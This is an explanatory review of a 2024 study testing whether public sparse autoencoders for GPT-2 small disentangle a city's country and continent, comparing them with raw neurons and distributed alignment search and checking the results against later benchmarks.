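# Chaudhary and Geiger's test of open-source sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small

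## What did the study test, and how does the test work?

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested whether four public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) separate two facts about a city, its country and its continent. An SAE is a network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a long list of features. The best of the four did about as well as the raw numbers inside the model, the other three did worse, and none came near a method that learns its features from labelled examples.

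GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, and interpretability researchers have studied it closely. For each token (a word or a piece of one), it keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. Each of its twelve layers reads this vector, computes something and adds the result back in. When the model completes "Paris is a city in the country of", the residual stream has to encode the fact that Paris is in France. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, would be much easier if one of the 768 numbers held the country and another held the continent.

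Individual dimensions usually don't correspond to single concepts. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share them, which researchers call superposition. Even when there is enough room, a concept may lie along a direction that runs diagonally across many dimensions, so that each of them carries part of that concept mixed with parts of others.

Chaudhary and Geiger use "neuron" to mean a single untransformed dimension of the residual stream, not a unit inside the MLP (the feed-forward part of each layer), as many readers will assume. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, the small sets of units that suffice to reproduce a behaviour. Circuits of units inside the MLP were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP output dimensions, and with a better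 method for scoring units they were about as small as circuits of SAE features. They suggest that this is because a nonlinear function acts on each MLP unit separately, which encourages concepts to line up with units during training (a "privileged basis"), while no such function acts on the outputs. The residual stream is a running sum of outputs like these, so there is not much reason to expect its dimensions to line up with concepts, and using them as the baseline seems to set a fairly low bar.

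### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE is an attempt to find better units without deciding beforehand what they should stand for. It has an encoder, which turns a hidden vector x into a much longer list of features f, and a decoder, which turns the features back into an approximate copy x̂ of the vector, the reconstruction:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_x) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and training sets the weights W and the offsets b. For a vector of 768 numbers the list f might have tens of thousands of entries. The standard training loss, averaged over a very large collection of hidden vectors, is

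‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the features, multiplied by a constant λ, so the loss is lower when most features are zero. The SAE therefore has to rebuild each vector from a handful of active features, and researchers hope that each feature learned this way corresponds to a single concept that a person could name. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components*, a 2023 summary of early work, also reported that artificially activating a feature changed a model's behaviour in predictable ways.

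Neither term of the loss measures any of this directly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature at a time could rebuild every vector perfectly by giving each its own feature, but would have no interesting structure. So they also checked whether single features predict known labels, such as the sentiment of a text, on 61 yes-or-no tasks. SAE features did substantially better than raw residual-stream dimensions.

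That evidence favours SAEs, but it is correlational. A feature might be active for every French city while the model relies on something else to answer where Paris is. Chaudhary and Geiger wanted to know about causation, that is, whether changing the feature changes the answer and whether anything else changes with it.

### Putting Tokyo's country into Paris

Their tool is the interchange intervention. Run the model on a prompt about Tokyo (the source) and record the values of some chosen features. Then run it on a prompt about Paris (the base), overwrite those same features with the recorded values, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. With M for the model, s for the source, b for the base and F for the chosen features, this is

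f = get(M, s, F)

ŷ = M_{F←f}(b)

where ŷ is the answer after the swap. If F holds the country and nothing else, the swap should turn "France" into "Japan" when the prompt asks for the country of Paris, and should leave "Europe" in place when the prompt asks for its continent. Copying the continent features should do the reverse, so that Paris moves to Asia and stays in France. (In their introduction Chaudhary and Geiger have the continent case the wrong way round, with "Europe" as the answer that should come out. The rule in their method section is the right one.)

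The swap takes more steps with an SAE. The experimenter encodes both hidden vectors, mixes the two lists of features, decodes the mixture and puts the decoded vector back into the model. The decoded vector is only an approximation, so some damage can occur even if the swap copies nothing. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, warn that the larger the reconstruction error, the less faithful the analysis is to the original model. Raw neurons have no reconstruction error, and a rotation of them can be undone almost exactly.

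RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models, is the benchmark from which the city task comes. Huang and colleagues score a set of features on two counts. "Cause" is the share of swaps in which the targeted attribute takes the source's value, and "Iso", for isolation, is the share in which the other attributes keep the base's value. The disentangle score is the average:

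Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

With only two attributes, this score is the average of the country accuracy and the continent accuracy. Copying every feature from Tokyo always changes the targeted answer as it should, but usually changes the other answer too. Copying nothing leaves both answers unchanged, so the targeted one is usually wrong. Either way the score is around 50 percent, or somewhat more because some pairs of cities share a country or a continent and count as correct by default. A useful score has to be above this baseline.

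A city's country determines its continent. If GPT-2 small worked out the continent from the country, no choice of features would make it possible to change Paris's country to Japan while leaving its continent as Europe. Huang and colleagues accept that two attributes may not be fully separable in a given model, and that finding this out would tell us something about the model. A low score for an SAE is therefore hard to interpret alone. The study needs independent evidence that the two attributes can be separated in GPT-2 small, and the supervised method described below supplies it.

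### Forty cities

Chaudhary and Geiger could use only 40 of the 3,552 cities in RAVEL. GPT-2 small is not good at geography, so they put five worked examples before each question. The country prompt lists Toronto, Beijing, Miami, Santiago and London with their countries before the city under test, and the continent prompt does the same with continents. They kept only cities for which the model then gave both the right country and the right continent. They also dropped every city whose name takes more than one token, to simplify the task and give the SAEs the best chance.

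The 40 cities form 1,600 combinations of base and source, including each city paired with itself. The country and continent targets have 1,600 interventions each. Chaudhary and Geiger split each set into 1,120 interventions for training (70 percent), 160 for validation (10 percent) and 320 for the final test (20 percent).

The study splits its data by pair, so a city in the test set will almost always have appeared in training too, with a different partner. RAVEL itself is stricter. One of its two settings holds out whole entities and the other holds out prompt templates, to check that the features work on new cases. Chaudhary and Geiger chose the easier arrangement on purpose, again to favour the SAEs. Their scores therefore describe how well a set of features works for these forty cities and these two prompts, and a set that relied on quirks of particular cities could still score well.

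Chaudhary and Geiger make every swap in the residual stream just after a given layer, at the token of the city under test. They wanted a location where the supervised method clearly beats raw neurons, since otherwise an SAE would have no room to improve on the neurons, and they found it in the early layers. The supervised score falls after layer 7, which they attribute to the model moving its information about the city to other tokens. They give the most detail for layers 1 and 5, counting from zero, because two of the four SAEs exist only for layers 1, 5 and 9.

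### The four autoencoders

Joseph Bloom released the simplest of the four sets of SAEs in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). It contains twelve SAEs, each with 24,576 features, or 32 for every dimension of the residual stream. He trained them on 300 million tokens of web text with the squared error and sparsity penalty given above, plus an extra term meant to revive features that had stopped activating. Depending on the layer, between 12 and 71 features are active on an average token. These SAEs looked good by the usual measures. When their reconstructions replaced the real vectors, GPT-2 small's prediction loss rose from about 3.3 to at most 3.57.

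OpenAI's SAE controls sparsity in a different way. Gao and colleagues keep the k largest features for each token and set all the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W_e(x − b_x))

Because k directly sets the number of active features, the penalty term is unnecessary and the loss is just the squared error. With the usual penalty, making any feature smaller lowers the loss, so training shrinks useful features along with useless ones. The top-k rule removes that bias. In OpenAI's comparisons, top-k SAEs also gave better reconstructions than standard ones at the same sparsity. OpenAI released a suite of top-k SAEs for GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small · 0-res_post_128k-oai*, a page in an online catalogue of SAE features, lists one with 131,072 features, but Chaudhary and Geiger do not specify which size they used.

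The remaining two come from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and are based on a different view of what an SAE should copy. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue that squared error is the wrong target, because a part of the vector can contribute a lot to the error and hardly affect the model's output. To train their end-to-end SAE, they run its reconstruction through the rest of GPT-2 small and compare the resulting predictions with the original ones. The loss is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, plus the sparsity penalty. The KL term replaces the reconstruction term in the standard loss, so this SAE is not trained to copy the hidden vector closely. Chaudhary and Geiger incorrectly describe the KL term as an addition to the standard loss.

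Braun and colleagues saw that, with this freedom, the altered vector might lead to the right predictions through computations in the later layers that the original model never performs. Their second version, end-to-end with downstream reconstruction, therefore adds a squared-error term for the residual stream at every later layer, though still none at the SAE's own layer. Both versions start with 46,080 features. In one comparison, three SAEs did similar damage to the model's predictions, but the standard SAE needed 69 active features per token, the end-to-end version 28 and the version with downstream terms 37. Before seeing any results, one might well have expected the Apollo SAEs to do best in a causal test, because their training already depends on how the features affect the output.

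### Choosing which features to copy

An SAE's features come without names. Somebody has to pick out the ones that carry the country, and checking tens of thousands by hand is not practical. Chaudhary and Geiger let gradient descent do it, with a technique called differential binary masking. Every feature gets a number m that training can adjust, and the value that goes into the model is a blend of the base value f_b and the source value f_s:

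f = (1 − σ(m/T)) ⊙ f_b + σ(m/T) ⊙ f_s

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. T is a temperature that falls linearly from 10 to 0.1 over 20 passes through the training data. For a feature with m = 1, σ(0.1) is about 0.52 at the start, so the blend is close to half and half, and it changes smoothly with m, so gradient descent can adjust m. At the end, σ(10) is above 0.9999, and the feature comes almost entirely from the source. A feature with m = −1 ends up almost exactly at its base value instead, so the blend becomes a nearly all-or-nothing choice for each feature.

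Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the model's answer after the swap and the target answer. For a country mask, the target is the source's country on country prompts and the base's continent on continent prompts, so a mask that also changes the continent does badly on continent prompts. The masking loss in RAVEL also penalizes copying too many features. Chaudhary and Geiger's stated loss has no such penalty, so the number of features a mask selects is not good evidence of how many it needs.

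### The supervised ceiling

Distributed alignment search (DAS) goes further and learns the features as well. It rotates the hidden vector into new coordinates, swaps some of those, and rotates back. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains some of both. The network adds the two neurons, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive.

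Next, we try to change only the first input. The base is (0, 1), for which the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94, and the source is (1, 1), for which they hold 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first input from the source should make both inputs 1 and the answer "true". Copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false". If we instead undo the 20-degree rotation, copy the first coordinate, and rotate again, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28. This gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, so the answer becomes "true". The network represents the two inputs separately, but along directions that don't line up with its individual neurons.

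For GPT-2 small nobody knows the right rotation in advance. DAS starts from a random orthogonal matrix R, treats the entries of Rh as the features of a hidden vector h, and adjusts R to minimise

CE(M_{F←get(M,s,F)}(b), y)

where CE is the cross-entropy and y is the answer the swap should produce. The language model itself stays frozen. In its original form DAS left the experimenter to settle how many rotated coordinates belong to a concept; *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns a mask for this along with the rotation. Chaudhary and Geiger do something similar, and train the binary mask and the rotation together. They call the outcome a "skyline", the level that features made for this very task can reach. (Geiger is an author of the study, of RAVEL and of DAS.)

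How far to trust that ceiling depends partly on how much freedom the method has. A rotation in 768 dimensions has almost 295,000 adjustable angles, while a mask over neurons has 768 switches. The training set has only 40 cities. Geiger and colleagues tested a related concern by running DAS on untrained networks, which contain no learned structure. In small networks it did no better than chance, but it began to steer the output once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. GPT-2 small is a trained model and the test pairs were new, so I would not read the ceiling as an artefact, but using different cities for training and testing would have made it more reliable.

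The masks over SAE features, the mask over raw neurons and DAS all train on the same labelled pairs. Only the SAE features themselves are unsupervised, since Bloom, OpenAI and Apollo had already trained the SAEs on general text, not for the city task. The SAEs get more help here than in RAVEL, where Huang and colleagues picked SAE features with a linear classifier and never trained the selection on the results of swaps. An SAE and the neuron baseline differ in the coordinates the mask can choose from and in the error that the SAE's reconstruction adds. Only DAS can use the labels to change the coordinates.

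## What did the study find, and how much do its numbers show?

DAS separated the two facts almost completely, with disentangle scores of 94 to 96. Raw neurons scored between 71 and 73, and only OpenAI's SAE kept up with them. Chaudhary and Geiger give the most detail for layers 1 and 5, with the country as the target of the swap in one set of tests and the continent in the other:

| Features | Layer 1, country | Layer 1, continent | Layer 5, country | Layer 5, continent |
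|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Raw neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 or 40 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end with downstream terms | 59 | 57 | 44 | 39 or 40 |

(The study's tables disagree about which Apollo SAE is which at layer 5, so it is unclear which of them scored 39 and which 40.)

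DAS only rotates the hidden vector, so Chaudhary and Geiger take its score to mean that GPT-2 small has separate linear subspaces for the country and the continent. An SAE whose features spanned those subspaces could have done equally well. The neurons scored lower, and Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that individual dimensions mix the two facts. The Bloom and Apollo SAEs scored lower still, which they take to mean that the features of these SAEs mix the facts even more. They add that the best SAE used the top-k design, which had already done well on sparsity and reconstruction, so the ranking seems to follow general progress in SAEs.

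The gap of more than 20 points between DAS and everything else is hard to dispute. The other comparisons depend on what a score of about 72 means, which is hard to tell from the averages alone.

### What a mask can score without separating anything

At layer 1, the neuron mask for the country copies 89 percent of the 768 dimensions from the source. After the swap, GPT-2 small gives the intended country 96 percent of the time but keeps the right continent only 46 percent of the time. The mask for the continent copies 12 percent of the dimensions. With that mask, the country stays the same 97 percent of the time, and the continent changes as intended 48 percent of the time. Both masks do very well on the country and badly on the continent, whichever they are meant to change.

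A mask that separated nothing would give much the same result. Let s be the percentage of test pairs in which both cities lie on the same continent. With the country as the target, suppose the mask copies everything. The country is then always right, and the continent, which should have stayed the same, is right only when the two cities share one:

score = ½ (100 + s)

Suppose instead that the continent is the target and the mask copies nothing. The country is again always right, and the continent, which should have changed, is right only when both cities are on the same continent. If s is 45, the same formula gives a trivial score of 72.5, almost exactly what the neurons and OpenAI's SAE scored.

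The opposite choices do worse. If the mask copies nothing when the country is the target, the score is ½ (100 + c), where c is the percentage of pairs that share a country. Cities in the same country are almost always on the same continent, so c can hardly be larger than s and is probably much smaller. A mask that can't separate the facts should therefore copy nearly everything for the country and nearly nothing for the continent. The neuron masks went in those directions.

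A value of 45 percent for s, the share of same-continent pairs, is plausible. Forty cities spread evenly over six continents would give about 17 percent, but the filtering for one-token names and correct answers could easily favour one or two continents. For example, a split of 24, 11 and 5 cities across three continents gives 722 same-continent pairs out of 1,600, or 45 percent. The continent accuracies also fit. For neurons they are 46, 48, 49 and 46 across the two layers and two targets, and for OpenAI's SAE they are between 48 and 53. We would expect them to be this stable if they mostly reflected the makeup of the test pairs.

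This is an inference, and s could be lower. If it were 30, the trivial score would be 65, and the neurons would have achieved some real separation. Chaudhary and Geiger draw dotted lines for an "empty intervention" in their chart of scores by layer. For the continent target, that line should sit at ½ (100 + s), so its height would test this inference. But they give no values for it in their text or tables, and never discuss how far the neurons rise above it. The paper doesn't list the forty cities either. In RAVEL, by contrast, Huang and colleagues included a row for copying the full representation, so that readers could compare each method with it. It scored 40.5 and 39.5 on their two test settings with Llama 2 7B.

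If s is around 46, the averages also understate how much better DAS is. Only pairs from different continents test whether a method can separate the facts, and these would make up 54 percent of the total. Neurons, with a continent accuracy of 46, would succeed on hardly any of them. DAS has a continent accuracy of 93 when the country is the target, so even if it got every same-continent pair right, it must have succeeded on about (93 − 46)/54, or 87 percent, of the different-continent pairs. On this reading, the mask could get almost no separation from either the neurons or the features of OpenAI's SAE, which tied with them.

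The close agreement between the country and continent columns adds little evidence, because the two columns measure nearly the same thing. Both require a hybrid with the country of one city and the continent of another. Putting Tokyo's country into Paris should produce the same vector as putting Paris's continent into Tokyo, and a mask that did one perfectly would do the other with every switch reversed. The equivalence isn't exact, because later words in the prompt already carry some information about the original city before the swap.

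### Damage from reconstruction

Some of the SAE scores are too low for entanglement to explain. If an SAE decoded its features without error, a mask could always score at least 50 by copying nothing. But Bloom's SAE scores 43 and 45 at layer 1, and the Apollo SAEs score between 39 and 44 at layer 5. Mask training may have failed to find even that trivial solution, but the error that an SAE adds when it decodes its features is a more likely cause. If copying nothing really scores about 73, decoding error is also a plausible cause of every score well below 73.

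Chaudhary and Geiger measured this damage directly. They replaced the vector at the city token with the SAE's reconstruction, swapped nothing, and counted how often GPT-2 small still gave the right answer. They did this separately for the prompts in the country and continent sets:

| SAE | Layer 1, country set | Layer 1, continent set | Layer 5, country set | Layer 5, continent set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
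| OpenAI | 95% | 95% | 88% | 90% |
| Bloom | 56% | 47% | 77% | 86% |
| Apollo, end-to-end | 67% | 35% | 84% | 76% |
| Apollo, with downstream terms | 1% | 0% | 83% | 61% |

(The layer 5 labels for the Apollo SAEs here follow the study's appendix.)

Multiplying a trivial score of 73 by the share of knowledge that survives gives a rough estimate of how each SAE would score from reconstruction damage alone. For OpenAI's SAE, the estimates are 69 at layer 1 and about 65 at layer 5, and the actual scores are 73 and 70. For Bloom's, the estimates are 41 and 34 at layer 1, where the actual scores are 43 and 45, and 56 and 63 at layer 5, where the actual scores are 64 and 62. The estimates are mostly a few points too low, but they show that reconstruction damage alone could account for most of the difference between these two SAEs. An SAE that loses half the model's knowledge would score only about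 50 even if its features separated country and continent perfectly. The low scores therefore don't establish that Bloom's features mix the facts more than neurons do.

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much knowledge is lost. At layer 9, the end-to-end Apollo SAE had more than twice the squared error of OpenAI's, but it kept 95 percent of the knowledge on both sets of prompts, while OpenAI's kept 91 and 96 percent. End-to-end training seems to have worked here as Braun and colleagues intended. Chaudhary and Geiger saw a similar pattern at layer 5 and called it weak evidence for the method.

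The layer 1 results for the Apollo SAE with downstream terms are inconsistent. With plain reconstruction, GPT-2 small kept 1 percent of its knowledge or none. But when the same SAE decoded a mixture of features from two cities, the model gave the intended country in 86 and 82 percent of cases. The mask can only select between base and source values, so it has no obvious way to repair a reconstruction that fails for nearly every city. Braun and colleagues also found that SAEs of this type did little harm at the same point in the model, with their two examples raising GPT-2 small's average prediction loss by only 0.015 and 0.039, from 3.139. An average over web text could hide the loss of some facts about cities, but that wouldn't explain the inconsistency within the study, where at least one of the two results probably contains a mistake.

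### Did each autoencoder get the right vectors?

Bloom's SAE also did far more damage in the study than one would expect from its published measurements. It removed half of the model's knowledge about forty cities. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom reported that the layer 1 SAE explained 98.4 percent of the variance in the vectors and raised the prediction loss only from 3.3 to 3.33.

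One possible reason is that people number layers differently. Neuronpedia lists Bloom's layer 1 SAE under "blocks.1.hook_resid_pre", which means he trained it on the input to block 1. Chaudhary and Geiger say they made their swaps after each block. The stream after block 1 is the input to block 2, so the right SAE for it is the one Bloom stored as "blocks.2.hook_resid_pre" in *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted*, his collection of the weights. Anyone who matched the layer numbers would have used an SAE trained one block too early.

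This is an easy mistake to make. When another researcher couldn't reproduce the loss figures in Bloom's post, Bloom suspected exactly this mix-up. (The cause turned out to be prompts longer than 128 tokens, the length he had used in training. The city prompts are well under that.)

Chaudhary and Geiger probably made the swaps after each block, as their paper describes. At layer 11, every SAE tested kept 100 percent of the knowledge, even Bloom's, which had an enormous squared error of about 850,000. That would make sense if the replacement came after the last block, when nothing at the city token can still affect the answer. However, Bloom's twelve SAEs cover the inputs to the twelve blocks, which match only eleven of the twelve positions after a block. Chaudhary and Geiger report Bloom figures for all twelve positions, so they either used an extra SAE for the last one or mismatched SAEs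 and positions somewhere. The error of Bloom's SAE at layer 10 is also about 160 times that of OpenAI's, which is hard to reconcile with the 91 percent of variance that Bloom reported there.

The layer 0 result, however, suggests that Chaudhary and Geiger did not apply the SAE after block 0. Bloom trained the layer 0 SAE on the token embeddings, before any block had processed them. Applying it after block 0 would probably give a very poor reconstruction, but 94 and 89 percent of the knowledge survived.

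A shift in numbering would not explain the Apollo results either. Braun and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream before attention layers 2, 6 and 10, which is the same as the stream after blocks 1, 5 and 9, where the study used them. Some other difference, perhaps in how the software loads GPT-2 small, might be involved. Chaudhary and Geiger don't say which SAE file they used at each position, so the question remains open, but checking the code that Chaudhary published as SAE-Ravel could settle it.

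The feature counts also look suspicious, but the counting method may explain them. The study reports that 98 percent of Bloom's features were inactive at layer 1, which leaves about 490 active, while Bloom's own average was 15 per token. The active share for OpenAI's SAE also rises from 2.3 percent at layer 1 to 4.9 percent at layer 5, although a top-k SAE with a fixed k should activate the same number of features for every token. The study may have counted every feature that was active for at least one of several cities. Forty cities with 15 features each could produce up to 600 active features.

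### How precise are the scores?

OpenAI's SAE scores one or two points higher than the neurons at layer 1 and two or three points lower at layer 5. The study reports no error bars or repeated runs, but a rough calculation shows that differences this small mean little.

With 320 independent test pairs and an accuracy p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/320). This gives 2.8 points for a continent accuracy of 47 percent and 1.1 points for a country accuracy of 96 percent. If the two errors are independent, the disentangle score has a standard error of

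½ √(2.8² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.5

or a 95 percent margin of about three points either way. If the 320 tests are divided between country and continent prompts, the margin is closer to four.

The pairs aren't independent, because they all come from forty cities. Each city appears in about 16 of the 320 pairs, so a method that fails on one city could lose five points of accuracy, or 2.5 points if it fails on only one of the two attributes and the score averages them. Comparisons between methods should be somewhat more reliable than this suggests, provided that every method was tested on the same pairs. Even so, the data aren't enough to tell whether OpenAI's SAE is slightly better or slightly worse than the neurons. DAS's advantage is far too large to be sampling error, at least for these cities.

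The reconstruction percentages are based on even fewer cases. They are all multiples of 1/112 for the country set and 1/128 for the continent set, which suggests that Chaudhary and Geiger scored 112 and 128 prompts. Forty cities and two questions give only 80 distinct prompts, so many of these must be repeats. Differences of a few points between SAEs are not meaningful here either, but the difference between 95 percent and 56 percent is.

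### Placing Japan in Europe

The choice of these two attributes would also complicate even a perfect experiment. A city's country determines its continent, so every pair that really tests separation requires a combination that no city has, such as Japan and Europe.

The high DAS score is evidence that GPT-2 small can nevertheless give such answers, unless the method learned the forty cities one by one. But it doesn't show that the model normally handles the two facts separately. When Huang and colleagues trained DAS on Llama 2 7B only to change one attribute of a city, such as its language, the swap tended to change the continent too. DAS became much better at leaving the continent unchanged once they added the other attributes to its training objective. Chaudhary and Geiger trained DAS with this kind of objective, whereas the SAEs learned their features without it.

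Suppose an SAE has a feature for Tokyo, or for Japanese cities. A person could easily name it, and the model might well use it. But copying it into Paris would change the answers for both country and continent, so it would fail the test. Neuronpedia shows a similar feature in Bloom's SAE for layer 0. Its automatically generated label is "references to specific geographical locations, specifically Monaco and Luxembourg", and it raises the score of the word "Monaco" far more than any other. The sparsity penalty may well favour features like this in early layers, where one feature for a place can incur a smaller penalty than separate features for its country and continent.

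A low disentangle score would then correctly show that a user can't change the country alone with any choice of the SAE's features, but it would be weaker evidence of whether those features are meaningful. Testing attributes without this kind of dependence would make the result easier to interpret. RAVEL already includes some, such as the gender and prize field of Nobel laureates, and Chaudhary and Geiger hoped to extend their test to more of RAVEL's attributes in larger models.

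## Does the result hold with other models, newer autoencoders and stricter controls?

The main result holds in larger models. SAE features are still no better than neurons overall at separating a city's attributes, and DAS is still better than both, though by a much smaller margin than in GPT-2 small. Some newer SAEs score higher than the standard design, but controls published in 2026 make it less clear what a high score proves.

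### Llama 2 and the 95 percent ceiling

Huang and colleagues had already found a similar ranking in the original RAVEL experiments, which tested Llama 2 7B on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. On entities held out of training, the average disentangle score was 48.6 for the SAE, 52.2 for masked neurons, 56.5 for DAS and 60.1 for multi-task DAS, which is also trained to leave the other attributes unchanged.

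This was weak evidence against SAEs, because the neurons had a mask trained on swaps and the SAE did not. The SAE was also small, with 16,384 features, or four per dimension, and Huang and colleagues trained it on only 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. Even so, it scored higher than the neurons on verbs, 48.1 to 43.4.

The Llama 2 results are more useful for judging the ceiling of about 95 that DAS set on GPT-2 small. Multi-task DAS, the closest comparison, scored about 74 for country and 81 for continent on unseen cities in Llama 2. The Llama 2 task was harder because each swap had to preserve five other attributes instead of one. But the GPT-2 small test used the same forty cities for training and testing, so DAS may have memorised some of them.

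It certainly had room to. Forty city vectors in a space of 768 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent. In that case, for any forty numbers y₁, …, y₄₀, there is a direction w that satisfies

w · hᵢ = yᵢ for every city i

because this is only 40 equations in 768 unknowns. A linear method could therefore give every city the right country label even if the model had no general direction for countries. Huang and colleagues saw something like this when they trained linear classifiers on Llama 2's layer 7 vectors. For cities that the classifiers had already seen, they predicted latitude almost perfectly, even in new prompts. For unseen cities, their accuracy was 18 percent for latitude, 78 percent for country and 96 percent for continent.

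DAS can't memorise as freely as a classifier, because the model's later layers are frozen. After a swap, those layers have to produce "Japan" from the altered vector, so attaching a label to each city is not enough. But on GPT-2 small, DAS could still search widely for vectors that work. At layer 1, Chaudhary and Geiger's masks copied 76 percent of the rotated dimensions for country and 21 percent for continent. In Llama 2, multi-task DAS scored highly with features that took up only 4 percent of the dimensions.

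DAS's success in the early layers of GPT-2 small is also a little suspicious. In Llama 2, the features that multi-task DAS found in early layers failed on unseen entities. For country, it could change the answer fairly reliably from layer 8, but it kept getting better at leaving other attributes unchanged until layer 16 of 32. In GPT-2 small, DAS scored about 95 throughout the first seven layers, although the model has done little processing in the earliest ones. Memorisation could produce this pattern, but so could the choice of cities. Every city name in the GPT-2 small test was a single token, so the token's embedding might already contain the city's location, whereas a model has to combine the pieces of a name that spans several tokens first.

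Some evidence also points against memorisation. At layer 16 of Llama 2, DAS scored 62.1 on unseen cities and 58.0 on familiar cities in new prompts, and multi-task DAS scored 73.4 and 70.6. If the method had mainly memorised cities, it should have done worse on the unseen ones. However, Huang and colleagues had hundreds of cities to train on, and features learned from forty might not generalise as well. The advantage of DAS over neurons is probably real, since it also appears on unseen entities, but its score of 95 may be well above what it could achieve on new cities in GPT-2 small.

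### Larger models and balanced prompts

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter version of the comparison in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They used two larger models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with public SAEs from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. They used the same masking method as Chaudhary and Geiger. Geiger also co-led this project, so it is not a fully independent replication.

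In half of the base prompts, the question was about the attribute the swap should change, and in the other half it was about a different attribute, so copying everything can't do well on both. Half of the source prompts were ordinary Wikipedia sentences that mentioned a city, which made the intended answer less likely to appear by coincidence.

Mueller and colleagues also dealt with the reconstruction damage that makes the GPT-2 small scores so hard to interpret. They measured what the SAE missed in the base vector and added it back after the swap. If h_b is the base vector, f_b its SAE features and f the mixture after masking, the new vector is

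h_new = h_b + W_d(f − f_b)

If the mask copies nothing, f equals f_b and the model receives its original vector unchanged, so passing a vector through the SAE does no harm by itself. But the correction also preserves any information about the base city that the SAE failed to capture, which could make the answer harder to change.

The scores below are averages over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

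| Features | Gemma, continent | Gemma, country | Gemma, language | Llama, continent | Llama, country | Llama, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| SAE | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
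| Full vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

Averaged over layers, the SAEs are one to four points below the neurons in all six columns. The best SAE layer is one point ahead of the best neuron layer for continent and language on Gemma, but a one-point difference means very little when each figure is the highest of many layers. In the other four columns, the best SAE layer is two to nine points behind.

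The full-vector row, where everything is copied, gives a baseline for judging separation. For continent on Gemma, the SAE's best layer scores 72 and the baseline is 62, so its features allow some separation. For country, the SAE's best score is 56, compared with a baseline of 57. Neurons reach 65 there, so the model contains some separation that the mask couldn't get from the SAE's features. Reconstruction damage no longer explains a gap like this, so MIB is better evidence than the GPT-2 small study that SAE features themselves are the problem.

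Principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, are also features chosen without supervision. They too score lower than neurons on average in every column. So the difficulty isn't specific to SAEs, and may come from choosing directions without knowing which attributes someone will want to separate.

DAS is still clearly ahead, but its averages for country are 57 and 58, far below the 94 it reached on GPT-2 small. In MIB, DAS could use only an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions and was trained on about 30,000 swaps involving many cities. The models and prompts also differ, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from any one change, but it is one more reason to treat 95 as the result of an easy case.

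Neurons also did better than SAE features on multiple-choice questions. One task was to change the model's record of the correct answer's position in the list of options without changing the letter attached to it. On easy school science questions, neurons averaged 63 on Gemma and reached 80 in their best layer, while the SAE averaged 54 and reached 70. This makes it unlikely that the SAEs' poor results are specific to geography questions.

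### Do newer designs help?

The choice of SAE matters. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained and compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, including RAVEL. The SAEs had about 4,000 to 65,000 features, with 20 to 1,000 active on each token. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL and the standard ReLU design did worst. This broadly fits the GPT-2 small ranking, where the top-k SAE came first.

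A Matryoshka SAE learns nested sets of features. The smallest set must give a usable reconstruction on its own, and each larger set adds detail. Karvonen and colleagues think this helps prevent general features from splitting into narrow ones.

One form of this problem, called feature absorption, may affect how SAEs represent countries and continents. Because every pig is a mammal, an SAE can activate one fewer feature by including "mammal" in its "pig" feature and using a separate feature for other mammals. Similarly, a Japan feature could include "Asia", leaving the general Asia feature inactive for Tokyo. No mask could then copy Tokyo's continent without its country. Karvonen and colleagues measured absorption using the first letters of words, not places, so this is only a plausible explanation of the RAVEL scores.

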